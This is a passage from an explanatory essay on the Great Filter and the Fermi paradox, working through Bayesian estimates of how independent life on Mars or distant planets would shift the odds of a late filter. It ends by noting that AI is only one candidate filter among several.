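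An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily evidence of a repeated evolutionary step could disappear. All land plants descend from a complex cell that turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis, which biologists long thought had happened only once. *Paulinella* did much the same thing independently about 100 million years ago, but only three such species are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived a billion years ago and died out, we would probably never have known that it existed.

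These arguments weaken the evidence for hard steps but don't show that the steps were easy, and Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter's model. *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković 2009) reported that confidence in the model was already falling. In the earlier budget example, someone who lowers their estimate of the chance of a hard past from 90% to 50% should also lower their estimate of the chance of an easy future from 45% to 32%.

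If Mills and colleagues are right, the silence also becomes harder to explain. Ćirković cites an estimate that the median Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is 1.9 billion years older than the Earth. If such planets usually develop at the Earth's pace, most should have passed our stage long ago. Either something stops civilisations after that stage, or few planets start with the conditions the Earth had. Mills and colleagues leave the second possibility open because they do not know how typical those conditions are.

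Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, reply that there are two especially hard steps, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. The code is useless without the molecular machinery that reads it, but the instructions for building that machinery are written in the code, so both had to appear together and stay stable. Prokopenko and colleagues see a similar problem in language and argue from game theory that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through either bottleneck.

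Humans have passed both, so this would be an early filter. But it remains a conjecture, and it fits poorly with Kipping's dates. The last common ancestor of all life already had a genetic code, so if that ancestor lived 4.2 billion years ago, the supposedly hard step took at most about 200 million years. That could still have happened by luck on one planet, but the 13 to 1 odds count against it.

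### Why Bostrom hoped for a dead Mars

Like Hanson, Bostrom argued in 2008 that finding life that arose independently on Mars would be bad news, because if life starts easily, a late filter is more likely. Wilman and colleagues quote his remark that "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit."

The strength of this argument depends on the prior, as Vilhelm Verendel and Olle Häggström found in a Bayesian analysis, *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2017). Suppose, for example, that there are 10¹⁰ suitable planets and three obstacles: the origin of life, the later steps up to our stage, and whatever lies ahead. Each obstacle is either easy, so that one planet in ten gets past it, or hard, so that only one in 10¹⁰ does. If all three were easy, there would be ten million visible civilisations. We see none, so at least one obstacle must be hard, and a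 single hard one is enough to explain the silence.

The table assumes that the three are independent and gives even odds to each of a hard origin and a hard future. Finding life that arose independently on Mars would almost rule out a hard origin.

| Prior chance that the later past steps were hard | Chance of a hard future, given the silence | The same, after finding independent life on Mars |
|---|---|---|
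| 90% | 51% | 53% |
| 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 10% | 65% | 91% |

Someone who is already confident that complex cells or intelligence were the hard part can greet Martian microbes almost calmly. Fossils of Martian animals with brains would be another matter, because they would exclude most of the remaining past steps as well. (Someone who accepts SIA already expects an easy past and a late filter, so neither discovery would change their view much.)

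Finding independent life on Mars could even be good news if the obstacles are linked. Suppose the origin of life and our future are either both easy or both hard, with a 50% chance of each, and the steps in between also have a 50% chance of being hard. Given that we see no other civilisations, the chance of a hard future is then 67%, and finding independent life on Mars would lower it to zero. A perfect link is unrealistic, but a partial one is possible. For example, frequent bursts of deadly radiation from exploding stars could both prevent life from starting and destroy civilisations, and finding life nearby would be evidence that such bursts are less destructive than feared.

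A lifeless Mars would be weaker evidence than Bostrom's remark might suggest. If Mars had a 50% chance of producing life even when life begins easily, finding none would lower the chance of a hard future in the middle row from 57% to 55%. Finding life would be much stronger evidence. In Spiegel and Turner's model, Mars was habitable for half a billion years, so if life begins at a rate of 0.001 per billion years, Mars had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing any. Martian life would favour a high rate over this low one by about 2,000 to 1, compared with 15 to 1 from life's early start on Earth.

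All of this requires Martian life to have begun independently of life on Earth. Meteorites have carried rock from Mars to Earth, and Carter thought it very plausible that our ancestors began on Mars. In that case, Martian fossils would be further evidence of the same origin and would not show that life begins easily.

### Two claims from 2025

In April 2025, a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at Cambridge reported signs of dimethyl sulphide, or a closely related gas, in the atmosphere of K2-18b, a planet 124 light years away. On Earth, almost all dimethyl sulphide comes from living things, mostly marine plankton. Other astronomers analysed the same data and found no convincing sign of either gas. Chemists had also found evidence of dimethyl sulphide in a comet, so it can form without life.

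In September 2025, scientists working with NASA's Perseverance rover described a Martian mudstone with small spots rich in vivianite and greigite, two iron minerals that microbes can help form on Earth. Chemical reactions without life can also produce them, and scientists will probably need to study samples in a laboratory on Earth to tell which explanation is right. The finding was not an accepted detection of life by the end of 2025.

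If both were confirmed, they would have different implications for the filter. The minerals could show that something once lived on Mars, but not that it was unrelated to us. To show that, researchers would need molecules they could compare with our own, which might reveal a different genetic code. Life on K2-18b would be much more likely to have a separate origin because the planet is so far from us. K2-18b is also over eight times as massive as the Earth, so life there would suggest that more kinds of planet are suitable than the budget includes. With more suitable planets and still no sign of other civilizations, p_past × p_future would have to be even smaller.

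### Locating the filter with a survey

Telescopes may eventually examine the atmospheres of many Earth-like planets. Mills and colleagues propose using the results to test the hard steps one by one, since Earth's atmosphere passed through recognisable stages. The table combines their proposal with Wilman and colleagues' suggestion to compare biosignatures and technosignatures.

| Finding | Most likely place for a major obstacle |
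|---|---|
| Many habitable planets, almost all lifeless | The origin of life |
| Few planets still habitable, almost all of those with life | Keeping a young planet habitable (the Gaian bottleneck) |
| Many planets with life, almost none with much oxygen | Photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen |
| Many old planets with oxygen-rich air, no technology | Complex life, intelligence, or a late filter |
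| Many planets with technology, none expanding | Between our stage and visible expansion |

Wilman and colleagues treat biosignatures without technosignatures as evidence of a late filter. But the same finding would fit a filter already behind us, because microbes could be everywhere while complex cells almost never evolve. They also point out that our technosignatures would be hard to detect from far away and may not last long, so a survey could miss thousands of civilisations like ours.

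They read the opposite result, technosignatures about as common as biosignatures, as a sign that the filter is behind us. Learning that many technological civilisations survive for a long time would be encouraging. But if such civilisations were common and none had spread across its galaxy, p_future would have to be tiny, no matter how good our chance of surviving.

Astronomers would learn surprisingly little from a survey that found no life. If they examined 100 Earth-like planets with instruments that never missed life, and found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence that life begins on fewer than about 3% of such planets. For the origin of life alone to explain why we see no other civilizations, it would have to be about 300 million times rarer than that. If they found life on one of the 100 planets, they could estimate that life begins on roughly 1% of such planets, and the remaining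 steps to a visible civilization would need combined odds of about 1 in 100 million.

### How much of this concerns AI

None of these observations distinguishes AI from other possible late filters. Suppose that independent life on Mars raises the chance of a late filter from 57% to 67%, as in the middle row of the earlier table, and that you attribute one-fifth of any late filter to AI. The chance that AI is the filter then rises from about 11% to 13%. The chances that the filter is nuclear war, a pandemic or the difficulty of travel between stars rise in the same proportion. As with the doomsday argument, you need other evidence to estimate AI's share of the danger.

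How a discovery would change the risk estimate depends on the kind of AI catastrophe. Grace and Lewis's argument implies that finding life on Mars would make a takeover followed by visible expansion less likely, and make it more likely that civilisations end, or stay at home, without leaving conspicuous machines behind.

To learn about AI in particular, astronomers would need to find the remains of a civilisation and work out what had happened to it. Long-lived industrial gases in the air of a planet with no other sign of activity might show that its civilisation had collapsed, but not whether an AI, a war or a disease was responsible.
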